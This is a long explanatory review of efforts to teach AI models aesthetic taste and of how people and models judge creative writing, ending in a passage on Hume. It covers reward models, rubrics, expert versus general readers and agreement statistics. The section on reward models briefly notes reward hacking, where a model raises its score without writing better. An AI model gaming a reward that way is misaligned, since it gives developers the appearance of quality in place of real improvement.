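# Teaching AI models taste: learning aesthetic judgement from few expert examples, and evaluating creative writing

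## What does it mean to teach a model taste?

Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse in fields where no rule decides which is better, such as fiction, photography or web page layout. Language and image models learn from examples, and AI researchers have tried to teach them some of this ability. The models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. No such check exists for a short story. Some people can judge one well, but they are few, their time is expensive, and they often disagree.

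Teaching models taste is already a business. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes how Figma, which makes design software, collects "great" and "good" examples from its own designers, and how Surge, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, has poets compare generated poems side by side. Contra, a hiring platform for creative workers, offers similar work at roughly $50 to $250 an hour. Its chief executive, Ben Huffman, doubts that any of this can give a model taste. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, thinks models will inevitably have taste, and very soon. Both men sell expert judgement to laboratories, so neither is disinterested. They may also mean different things by "taste".

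### Recognising, producing and explaining

Someone with taste might be able to recognise which of two works is better, to produce good work, or to explain why a work is good. People often have one of these abilities without another. Most readers can tell a gripping thriller from a dull one but couldn't write either, and many novelists are bad at explaining what they do.

People and models usually find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, gives this as a core reason for collecting human comparisons. Researchers call the difference the generation–verification gap. The training method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* depends on this gap, using a model's judgements of its own outputs to improve those outputs without new human labels.

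In a model, though, skill at producing does not guarantee skill at judging. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested language and image models and found that they can generate impressive work without understanding it equally well, although the results varied by task. Those models are now old, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) offers more recent evidence that the two abilities can change separately. It followed two families of small open models through successive stages of training and tested every stage both as a writer of very short stories and as a judge of story pairs. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured by a model from outside the family, they became 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per word-fragment in one family and about 24 per cent less in the other. The judging hardly changed, and the best estimate for every trained judge was that its preference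 for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, however, the study cannot rule out a shift of about five points on the most unequal pairs.

Explaining is harder to pin down, partly because people can agree about a quality that they struggle to define. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one model can pass a concept to another. The first model labels a set of texts by a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second sees only the texts and labels, and writes down a rule to explain them. The researchers then apply both rules to new texts and measure how far the labels match. Across about 1,200 concepts, those that depend on a local pattern, such as the surprise ending, passed between models well. Others, such as "comic voice", seemed to hit a ceiling that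 larger models did not raise, and adding examples helped little. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly on 76 per cent of the concepts that the models struggled to pass on, so the ceiling is a limit of these models and does not prove that comic voice cannot be judged.

Human readers also differ in how they explain their preferences, and recording only which passage they chose leaves those explanations out. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 expert readers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, and 131 general readers to choose between short literary passages and give reasons. The general readers mostly wrote about flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, a character's inner life, imagery and syntax.

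### How a model learns

Training begins with pretraining. Developers show a language model a huge amount of text and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next word-fragment. They train an image model on pictures, typically with captions, to recover a picture from random noise. The result is a base model, which continues patterns and does little else. Lambert notes that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

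A language model's training text includes both excellent and terrible novels, and the model is rewarded for imitating either accurately. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments from 2019 and 2020, argues that a model that learns only to imitate therefore produces average text. The experimenter expected that labelling the training texts by quality and then asking the model for five-star text would fail, because quality is a much subtler property than genre or authorship.

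The next step is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights using a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example is a demonstration, a finished piece of work for the model to imitate. To make a general assistant, developers use requests paired with good answers. The early recipe that Lambert describes used about 10,000 of these pairs, and a later open recipe used about a million. To teach a literary style, developers can use books. Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned models on the complete works of individual authors. The model still learns by prediction, so it gets better at resembling the examples, and any taste it learns in this step comes from the developers' choice of examples.

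Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. The model writes several responses to a request, each response gets a score called a reward, and the training program shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, including its bad ones, which it never sees when learning by imitation. It can also, in principle, end up better than the average of the examples it copied, though all of this depends on where the rewards come from.

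### Rewards for sums and rewards for stories

For some tasks, a short program can calculate the reward. Lambert gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function on a few inputs and checks the outputs, which programmers call a unit test. Rewards calculated this way are called verifiable rewards. They take little enough compute that a model can attempt the same problems hundreds of times, and they stay reliable however many attempts it makes.

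Now suppose a user asks for a moving story about a father and his daughter. A program can count the words and confirm that a father appears, but it cannot compare the story with a correct answer, because there isn't one. *LitBench* (2025), a test of systems that evaluate creative writing, points out that two authors can answer the same prompt with different and equally valid stories. Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model, and asks which is better. A reader may well have a firm opinion, but there is no correct answer to check it against.

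Developers ask people to read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, which produces a preference pair. People find this easier than giving marks out of ten. But reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and there are often hundreds of thousands of attempts, too many for a panel of readers to score. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the readers would have chosen, and use it to score the attempts.

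The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Suppose the reward model gives story A a score of 2 and story B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a reader will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent.

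Training uses readers' choices to improve the reward model's scores, which are poor at first. For each preference pair, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reader's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is about 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the penalty over all the pairs. A related method, direct preference optimization, uses the same pairs to adjust the writing model itself, without a separate reward model.

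The formula assumes that each work has a single underlying strength and that every choice is a noisy measurement of it. That is a strong assumption for poems, particularly if good judges disagree. A standard reward model also gives a score without reasons, which *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes in earlier systems for scoring stories. Because the score only approximates what readers think, a model can learn to raise it without writing any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

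### Model judges, rubrics and examples in the prompt

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares responses, often without special training. The developer gives it instructions, the original request and two responses, and asks which response is better. Lambert reproduces one widely used set of instructions, which directs the judge to ignore the length and order of the responses because both tend to influence judges. Unlike a standard reward model, a model judge can explain its choice in writing, but the choice can be wrong even when the explanation is fluent.

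A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a response. In one of Lambert's examples, the request is for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric has ten items. One requires exactly five distinct artefacts, and another requires informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity. A grader can check the first by counting, but judging whether language is engaging still takes taste, so the rubric narrows the original problem without solving it.

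In-context examples are placed in the prompt. The model can follow their pattern while it answers, but its weights stay the same and the effect ends with the prompt. The examples can be pieces of writing to emulate or judgements of writing. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried the second kind, giving a small grading model five worked examples of a stronger grader's assessments of short stories. The approach is appealing because even a busy editor could mark five stories.

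### Many books, few verdicts

Demonstrations of good writing are abundant. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite a court's finding that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, obtained about five million books from one pirate library and two million from another. They also cite a separate count of roughly 746,000 dated fiction titles in the first library. Designers have plenty of examples too. Krea, which makes image and video generators, has gathered millions of references for film angles, printing techniques and building materials, according to Fast Company.

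A published novel gives a little evidence of an editor's judgement, since an editor chose it. But it doesn't include the manuscripts the editor rejected, or a note on which chapter nearly led to its own rejection. An expert verdict is a judgement by a trained practitioner, such as a score, a choice between two works or a critique. Expert verdicts supply this missing information, but someone has to produce each one deliberately.

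The number of ratings used to train models on taste is discouraging. In the 2019–20 experiments, about 7,400 ratings of generated music and poetry brought no clear gain, and samples from the model trained on them won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The experimenter suspected that there were too few ratings, since earlier work by OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 for some tasks, though poor settings could also explain the result. Ye and Benton used a far more capable model, but training it directly on expert scores still took roughly 100,000 graded stories. This was possible only because their "expert" was another language model. At ten minutes per thousand-word story, a person would need nearly 17,000 hours to grade that many, which would cost more than $800,000 at $50 an hour.

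Verdicts from ordinary readers are easier to collect. *LitBench* assembled 43,000 story comparisons from a Reddit writing forum, but these reflect the preferences of whoever happened to be reading. Verdicts with reasons attached are scarcer. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to critique stories as a skill in its own right, but covered only creative stories in English, mainly because no suitable feedback annotations existed for other genres and languages.

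Some people who train models lean, with reservations, towards the view that more verdicts would solve the problem. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, a newsletter essay by the textbook's author, blames flat AI prose on how developers train and sell models: style competes with many other goals, averaging over users suppresses quirks, and good writing brings in little money. On this view, a great machine writer is some way off but not fundamentally impossible. The 2026 post *reinforcement learning agency and taste*, written by a mathematician and a Claude model on the forum LessWrong, argues that the obstacle lies in the learner. People acquire literary taste from noisy and partial feedback, the post argues, so the lack of a verifiable reward cannot be the whole explanation. A pretrained model has had no say in what it learns from, and the post suggests that this may matter more. Huffman's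 objection is more fundamental than either of these, because if taste requires a life to draw on, neither better data nor a better learning method will supply it.

These views call for different spending. If the problem is the data, laboratories should hire more editors and ask them better questions. If the problem is the models, those editors' judgements will be wasted until the learning method improves. And if good judges of writing share no common standard, a developer has to decide whose taste to teach before paying for any of this work.

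## How do human readers evaluate creative writing?

To compare many stories, researchers have to turn readers' reactions into numbers. They can do this in several ways, and the choice of method and of readers can change the winner. In one experiment with five-sentence stories, two judges with creative writing experience put human writers well ahead of language models, while general readers put the models well ahead.

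### Rating without criteria

Psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982). A researcher asks a group of people to make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem, and gives the results to several judges who know the field. Each judge works alone and rates every piece for creativity relative to the others. The researcher doesn't define creativity for the judges or train them to agree. If their ratings agree anyway, each piece's score is the average of its ratings.

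Amabile's technique deliberately gives judges no definition of creativity. A work counts as creative if suitable judges independently recognise it as creative. If the judges worked from a checklist, they might agree only because they had all read the same one.

Such a score rates a work relative to its batch, so a 4 among schoolchildren's poems is hardly comparable to a 4 among published poems. Judges may also agree because they attended the same sort of writing programme and reward the same fashion. Someone also has to choose the judges, and *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) notes that researchers still argue about how much expertise they need. Most of the evidence favours experts, or "quasi-experts" with some relevant training, over novices.

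### Fourteen yes-or-no questions

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues introduced the Torrance Test for Creative Writing in *Art or Artifice?* (2024). An expert reads a story, answers 14 yes-or-no questions about it and gives reasons. The questions include whether the ending feels earned or arbitrary and whether the story avoids clichés. They are grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The test's name and these four headings come from a psychological test of the 1960s. The score is the share of questions on which the story passes.

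Ten experts applied the test to 48 stories, with three experts to each story. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models from 2023 wrote the other 36 from summaries of the same plots. The magazine's stories passed about 85 per cent of the tests, the best model's about 30 per cent and the weakest model's about 9 per cent. These figures are out of date, because developers have since replaced all three models several times. The comparison also favoured the magazine, because its editors choose from a very large number of submissions, whereas the models' stories were not selected in this way.

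The total score can also be misleading because every question has the same weight. A story with vivid scenery and sensible pacing can get most of the points even if it lacks substance.

### Side by side

In a blind pairwise comparison, a reader sees two pieces without their authors' names and picks the better one. The results are reported as a win rate or, when many AI models are compared, as a ranking calculated from all the wins and losses using the Bradley–Terry model. Neither shows how good the pieces were, because a reader picks a winner even when both stories are tedious.

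The choice of pairs can also favour one side. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* describes a *New York Times* quiz that asked readers to choose between passages by famous authors and by Claude Opus 4.5 in five pairs. Readers split 50–50 between an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and Claude's passage. This tie is hard to interpret, because most readers may have barely been able to choose, or half may have loved McCarthy's sentences and the other half hated them. Claude also had a head start, because the quiz's makers gave it the human excerpt and asked for its own version, so it only had to rewrite a scene McCarthy had invented.

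Chatbot arenas run blind comparisons on a huge scale. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The votes are plentiful and cost almost nothing. Surge AI objects that voters often spend only a few seconds on a pair, which favours confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrases over qualities that take longer to notice. Its staff have seen stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, an inconsistency that a hurried voter will miss. Surge offers no measurements of how long voters take, but its objection is plausible for all but very short pieces.

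Surge built its own ranking, Hemingway-bench, around slower reading. The judges are professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers, whom Surge chose for their record on its platform. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons and explained their choices. They scored each response for overall quality and on eight narrower criteria, including coherence, humour and whether it reflected what the user wanted but hadn't said. One judge couldn't make sense of a story by the model Kimi 2.5 at first, but by the third paragraph had begun to find it creative and original. Someone voting after ten seconds might well have chosen the other story, which the judge thought predictable and dull.

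In the results Surge published with its description of the method, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places. Both companies have since released newer models. The requests include bedtime stories and Beat poetry, but also a lot of non-literary writing, such as business documents and emails to landlords. Surge's judges found one version of GPT-5.2 excellent at professional emails and weaker at creative work, so a different mix of requests could change the ranking.

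Surge sells expert judgements, so a benchmark in which experts catch what crowds miss is good advertising for the company. In its account, Surge gives no figures for how often its judges agreed with each other, the obvious thing to check.

### Sixty models and sixty people

Ismayilzada and colleagues asked 60 people from an online recruitment site and 60 models to write stories of at most five sentences. Each story had to contain three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. Each person and model wrote stories for four sets of words, and 431 stories remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones.

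Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience served as the experts and rated every story. A group of 96 general readers covered 273 of the stories, with five readers to each. Three language models also rated the full set. These were the average ratings for creativity, out of five:

| Raters | People's stories | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| General readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
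| Three model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The researchers then looked for measurable features of the stories that predicted these ratings. For the experts, the best predictor by far was semantic diversity, meaning how far a story's content lies from the other stories written for the same three words. Varied phrasing and shifts in meaning between sentences helped slightly. The study also measured novelty, based on how loosely a story's main words relate to one another. People's stories scored higher on novelty, but it had no detectable link with the experts' ratings after controlling for the other measures. The experts' ratings and the automated measures therefore both favored people's stories, but the measures only partly explained the experts' preference.

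General readers gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words, which favoured the models' longer stories, and lower ratings to stories that differed from the rest. The model judges' ratings followed much the same pattern. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that untrained readers take complexity for creativity.

The experts' judgements may also have differed from general readers' because the experts read far more of the stories. Each expert read all 431, whereas a general reader read about 14. The models' stories tended to share themes, such as magical transformations, so the experts may have tired of repetition that general readers had little chance to notice. The results can't separate the effect of this exposure from that of the experts' greater training.

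The experts weren't told who had written each story, but they guessed correctly 94 per cent of the time whether it was a person or a model, so some of their low marks may reflect a dislike of machine writing. But recognising machine writing doesn't always lower a rating. General readers guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time and still rated the models' stories more than a point higher.

The study followed the consensual technique only loosely, because it gave its raters definitions of creativity, novelty, surprise and effectiveness. The definitions did little to help the experts separate these qualities. Their ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness were strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.89), so the four scores probably mostly reflect one overall impression.

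### What an author's name does to a rating

Experimenters can measure how much readers mind machine writing by misleading them about who wrote a text. Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg of Villanova University did this in *Bot or not*, a 2025 preprint published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In the preprint's first study, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by either a person or a model. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had.

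*People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that readers rated a machine-written story as better and more absorbing than a human-written one. They also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. Ratings were highest for machine-written stories labelled as human-written.

In two further studies, 905 adults read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from, but did no better than chance. People who claimed expertise with AI tended to guess better, but those who claimed expertise with fiction didn't. General readers did much better with five-sentence stories, at 81 per cent, but they saw more stories, and some of the 60 models were probably easy to spot.

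The published version of *Bot or not* had 1,682 readers, three human stories and three versions that a model generated from them, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Six stories are too few to represent fiction in general, and the model again had a human original to work from.

In *On the Experience of AI-Generated Stories*, Appel, Malecki, Messingschlager and colleagues had 380 people each read one of 200 stories, half written by humans and half by machines. Readers found the two kinds equally entertaining but were less absorbed in the machine-written stories, which contradicts *Bot or not*. This study is the better guide to how the two kinds compare in general because it used many more stories than *Bot or not*, but an average of two readers per story is too few to tell us much about any one of them.

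The effect of the label is more consistent. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes an experiment in which researchers told a third of readers that a chatbot had written the poems, told a third that a person had, and told the rest nothing. Readers who were told that the author was human gave higher ratings, regardless of who had written the poems. Readers who were told nothing preferred the chatbot's poems. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study from the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in which a machine label also lowered ratings. The researchers found this effect very hard to reduce.

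### Should a judge know who wrote it?

Calling this penalty a bias assumes that the author's identity shouldn't matter. The writer Lincoln Michel (2026) disagrees in *Of Course It's Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art*. He argues that people already judge works by more than what is on the page. For example, they think less of a memoir after learning that its author made it up, and are less impressed by a photorealistic painting that turns out to be a photograph.

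Michel adds that originality depends on facts outside the text. He imagines two equally good novels about a fellowship that overthrows a dark lord, one that inspired Tolkien and one that imitates him. Most readers would admire the first more. He sees no hypocrisy in enjoying a story and then thinking less of it after learning that a model wrote it, just as a customer can enjoy a yogurt and still object when they learn it wasn't fat-free.

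Research on reading gives him some support. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews evidence that readers guess what an author meant and use that guess to interpret the text. In one earlier experiment, people found the same metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when they believed a famous poet had written them instead of a computer program. A label may therefore change how readers interpret a text as well as how they rate it.

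The case for blind judging is that readers who know who or what wrote a piece may stop paying attention to the writing. *Creative Writing and AI* (Park, 2026) describes a 2024 competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that accepted human, machine and mixed work and didn't tell the judges which was which. Michel conceded in an earlier essay, *MFA vs. LLM*, that too many people dismiss machine writing by reflex, but complained that AI enthusiasts praise outputs they would ignore if a person had written them. Hiding the author's identity would deal with both problems.

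Several of Michel's examples, such as the fabricated memoir and the mislabelled yogurt, involve deceiving the customer, which an openly machine-written novel doesn't do. His Tolkien example is stronger because it applies even when everyone is honest. A judge who doesn't know which work came first can't reliably tell invention from imitation. In both the *Times* quiz and *Bot or not*, the model had reworked a human original, and blind readers had no way to credit the original's author.

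Literary prizes already have to take a position on AI writing. In June 2026, after allegations that AI had written some of the entries for its short story prize, the Commonwealth Foundation asked the winners for drafts and outlines, and then cleared the winners. McLennan (2026), in *AJ Chronicles*, complains that the foundation cared more about how the writers had worked than about which writing was best. An essay in Public Seminar (2026) argues only that publishers should tell readers when a writer has used AI, so that readers can decide whether to read the work.

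For training a model, ratings are more useful when readers don't know whether a person or a model wrote the text. A developer can't change the fact that a model wrote it, so a low score for that reason alone teaches the model nothing about writing. But someone deciding whether to buy and read a novel has good reason to want to know whether a model wrote it.

### From a page to a novel

Most of these tests use texts that take only a few minutes to read. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence compared flash fiction (complete stories of about a page) by established authors with a model's. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the 964 voters correctly identified the origin of only three of the eight stories and, on average, rated the model's stories higher.

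Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, says he hates this result. He also says AI does best at flash fiction and gets worse as the work gets longer. The authors in his test mostly write long series, so flash fiction is outside their speciality. He chose it anyway because he wanted a contest that either side might win. Newer models may be able to write well at greater length than the ones he tested, but another page-long contest wouldn't show it.

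In *A simple question about AI and art*, Mauk writes that he doesn't go to a bookshop to buy a paragraph of Cormac McCarthy. He suspects that readers value clarity and simple rhetorical devices more in a stray paragraph than in the middle of a book. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read thinks it's obvious that most people would struggle to identify well-prompted AI writing in isolation, and wonders what anyone gains from more quizzes.

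Readers who see only an excerpt can't judge whether the ending resolves something set up 300 pages earlier, or whether the narrator is still enjoyable after six hours. They also can't tell whether a stylistic habit will become tiresome. One of Surge's judges counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of a story and found them excessive to the point of parody. Milder overuse might not bother readers for a page but might tire them by chapter four.

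Having people compare whole novels would be expensive. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read, so comparing two takes twelve. Repeating Hemingway-bench's 5,000 comparisons with novels would take 60,000 hours of reading and cost $3 million at $50 an hour.

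## How far do experts agree on what is good?

Expert readers are worth paying mainly if they agree with one another. When two editors pick different stories, a developer has no obvious way to turn their choices into one training label. Published figures for agreement on creative work are mostly low, and researchers disagree about why. Experts may share a standard but apply it inconsistently, or they may want different things from a story.

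### Agreement beyond luck

Suppose two editors read the same 100 pairs of stories and pick the better one from each, and their choices match in 70 pairs. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would match in about 50. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two editors, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. When the two options are equally popular, chance agreement is one half and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one.

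When one option is chosen much more often than the other, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. If both editors reject 90 manuscripts in every 100, they would agree on 82 by chance (81 shared rejections and one shared acceptance), so agreement on 88 gives a kappa of only 0.33. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of bias in judgements of literary style, reports a real example. Two people sorted readers' reasons into categories, and on the fuzzier categories they agreed 71 to 74 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.27 to 0.34.

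Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, and it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that the two measures converge as the data grow, for plain categories with no missing ratings. Both fall below zero when judges agree less often than they would by chance.

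### Where designers agree

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among 28 professionals from Contra's network. They judged AI-made landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos, with about five judges per field. The work had three phases: ideation (looking for a direction), mockup (developing it) and refinement (requesting small corrections). For each request, the judges compared four models' outputs in all six pairings. They also scored every output from 1 to 5 for following the request, usability and visual appeal, and gave reasons. In total, they made about 15,000 judgements.

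The judges agreed most about technical correctness and visual hierarchy, which means arranging a design so that viewers see the important things first. Nearly all of them marked a design down if its text was illegible. Among competent designs, they disagreed about aesthetic direction and how much conceptual risk to take. One judge called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Hopkins and colleagues also found more agreement about whether an output followed the request than about its visual appeal. Their tables give alpha by model and phase instead of by scale, so the size of that difference is hard to judge.

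As the work progressed, experts agreed more about advertising images and less about landing pages. Kendall's W measures how similarly several judges rank the same items. It is 1 when their rankings are identical, and would average 0.2 for five judges ranking at random. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 in ideation to 0.44 in mockup and 0.55 in refinement, as the judges turned to things they could check, such as typography. Typography came up in 3 per cent of comments at the start and about 34 per cent at the end. For landing pages, W fell from 0.48 in ideation to 0.29 in mockup, then rose to 0.33 in refinement. One model's pages stood out at first, but by refinement all four models made pages that worked, and the judges relied on personal preference.

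The alphas look much worse. Hopkins and colleagues computed one for each model in each field and phase, 60 in all. Half are below 0.15, twelve are negative and only four exceed 0.5. But each alpha covers a single model's outputs, which may be about equally good, and judges find it hard to agree on small differences. In the ideation phase for landing pages, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of −0.06 but won 80 per cent of its comparisons, so the judges largely agreed that its pages were best.

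Hopkins and colleagues argue that professional disagreement reflects real differences in taste. They want developers to make models reliable where experts agree and adjustable where they don't. The advice is sensible, but the benchmark can't show that the disagreement comes from taste. It had only one round of judging, so it can't distinguish a judge who was tired or undecided from one with unusual preferences. Contra finds work for these professionals, so it also gains if developers conclude that they need many of them.

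### How accurate could a perfect judge be?

Disagreement among experts limits how often any model judge can match them. Suppose each pair of stories has a common verdict, and each expert independently reaches it with probability q. Two experts agree when both reach it or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

With two balanced options, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, which simplifies to (2q − 1)². Solving for q gives q = (1 + √kappa) / 2.

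*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports kappas for judgements of writing quality by readers with a master's degree in writing and by general readers. The table applies the formula to these kappas. Its last column gives the smallest odd number of readers whose majority vote would reach the common verdict at least 95 per cent of the time.

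| Readers, and the models they compared with human writers | Kappa | Two readers agree | One reader matches the common verdict (q) | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 0.41 | 70% | 82% | 5 |
| General readers, prompted models | 0.08 | 54% | 64% | 33 |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 0.67 | 84% | 91% | 3 |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 0.12 | 56% | 67% | 21 |

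When the writing comes from prompted models, a judge that always gave the experts' common verdict would match a single expert only 82 per cent of the time. A second expert would match the first about 70 per cent of the time, so a model judge that scores 75 per cent against single experts does better than another expert would. Kappa depends on the works as well as the readers, since the experts agreed much more when the models had been fine-tuned.

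Using general readers may save money if each costs less than a seventh as much as an expert, but the two groups tend to prefer different passages. When they compared human writing with passages from prompted models, general readers leaned towards the models' passages, while experts strongly preferred the human ones. A vote among 33 general readers would reliably identify the passage that general readers prefer, but an expert might dislike it.

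The calculation also assumes the same q for every pair, but real pairs vary. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) found that readers gave similar scores to the stories they liked best and disagreed much more about those with middling averages. This variation lowers the highest rate at which a judge can match a single expert. In an extreme case, experts might be unanimous on 41 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Kappa would still be 0.41, but a perfect judge would match a single expert only about 70 per cent of the time, and adding more readers would not settle the split pairs.

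The ceiling could be higher, because the formula also assumes that the experts chose each option equally often. That is right if the researchers counted choices as "left" and "right". If they counted "human" and "machine", chance agreement was higher, because these experts chose the human passage roughly three times in four, and the ceiling would be about 87 per cent.

### Noise or taste?

If 100 experts split 82 to 18 over which of two stories is better, the 18 may share the majority's standard and have made a mistake, or they may prefer a different kind of story and choose the same way if asked again. Kappa would be the same in both cases. Collecting more votes averages out mistakes, but if the experts differ in taste, it only gives a more precise estimate of how many hold each preference. In that case, a model judge that knew each reader's preferences could predict more than 82 per cent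 of their choices correctly.

Assuming there is one right answer can also penalise good judges. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for separating real disagreement from careless labelling. It warns that traditional models can make skilled raters look incompetent when a minority of them consistently disagree with the rest.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides preferences into four parts: what a program can check, what a rubric can state, what people share but can't put into words, and a remainder called "noise & personal preference". The paper draws on 317 million judgements, mostly votes and other reactions from online readers, but doesn't separate noise from personal preference. Votes are little help with this because people seldom vote twice on the same item, which would help show whether their preferences are stable.

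Researchers can separate noise from differences in personal standards by asking the same people again. If disagreement is all noise, people should contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports such a test as correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When participants rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, their own two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings at 0.79, so they mostly shared a standard. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for personal standards.

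The gap was far wider for abstract art. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people's ratings of artworks correlated at 0.71 with their own earlier ratings but only about 0.2 with other people's. The researchers attribute about 75 per cent of taste in abstract art to private preference, compared with 40 per cent for attractive faces. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability statistic unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.92 for the same artworks. It rises with the number of judges, so it can be high even when individual judges agree little.

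People's ratings can also contain substantial noise. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* attributes 59 to 75 per cent of the stable differences in how much people liked voices to private taste, but the average listener's two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.49.

There is less evidence about professionals judging texts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they collected again, and their percentages would fit as few as eight. They argue that expert disagreement often reflects legitimate diversity, and *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise calls it a structural property of creative evaluation.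 But the retest, though possibly small, is evidence that individual experts' scores are also unstable.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) suggests that disagreement about fiction partly reflects taste. The study combined five collections of ratings, covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories and synopses, and identified the textual features that best predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly general readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to range of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotional tone. Random mistakes alone wouldn't produce this pattern. However, the general readers and the critics came from different collections and had read different texts, which may explain some of the contrast. Having editors judge the same stories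 twice, some months apart, would test more directly whether their disagreements reflect taste or error.

### Hume's wine tasters

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argued that some differences in taste are errors and others are blameless. He accepts that beauty belongs to feeling, but denies that everyone's feelings deserve equal authority. The view he opposes holds that all tastes are equally right because "Beauty is no quality in things themselves" and exists only in the mind. Hume writes that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. He thinks people believe tastes are equal only when the works being compared are close in quality.

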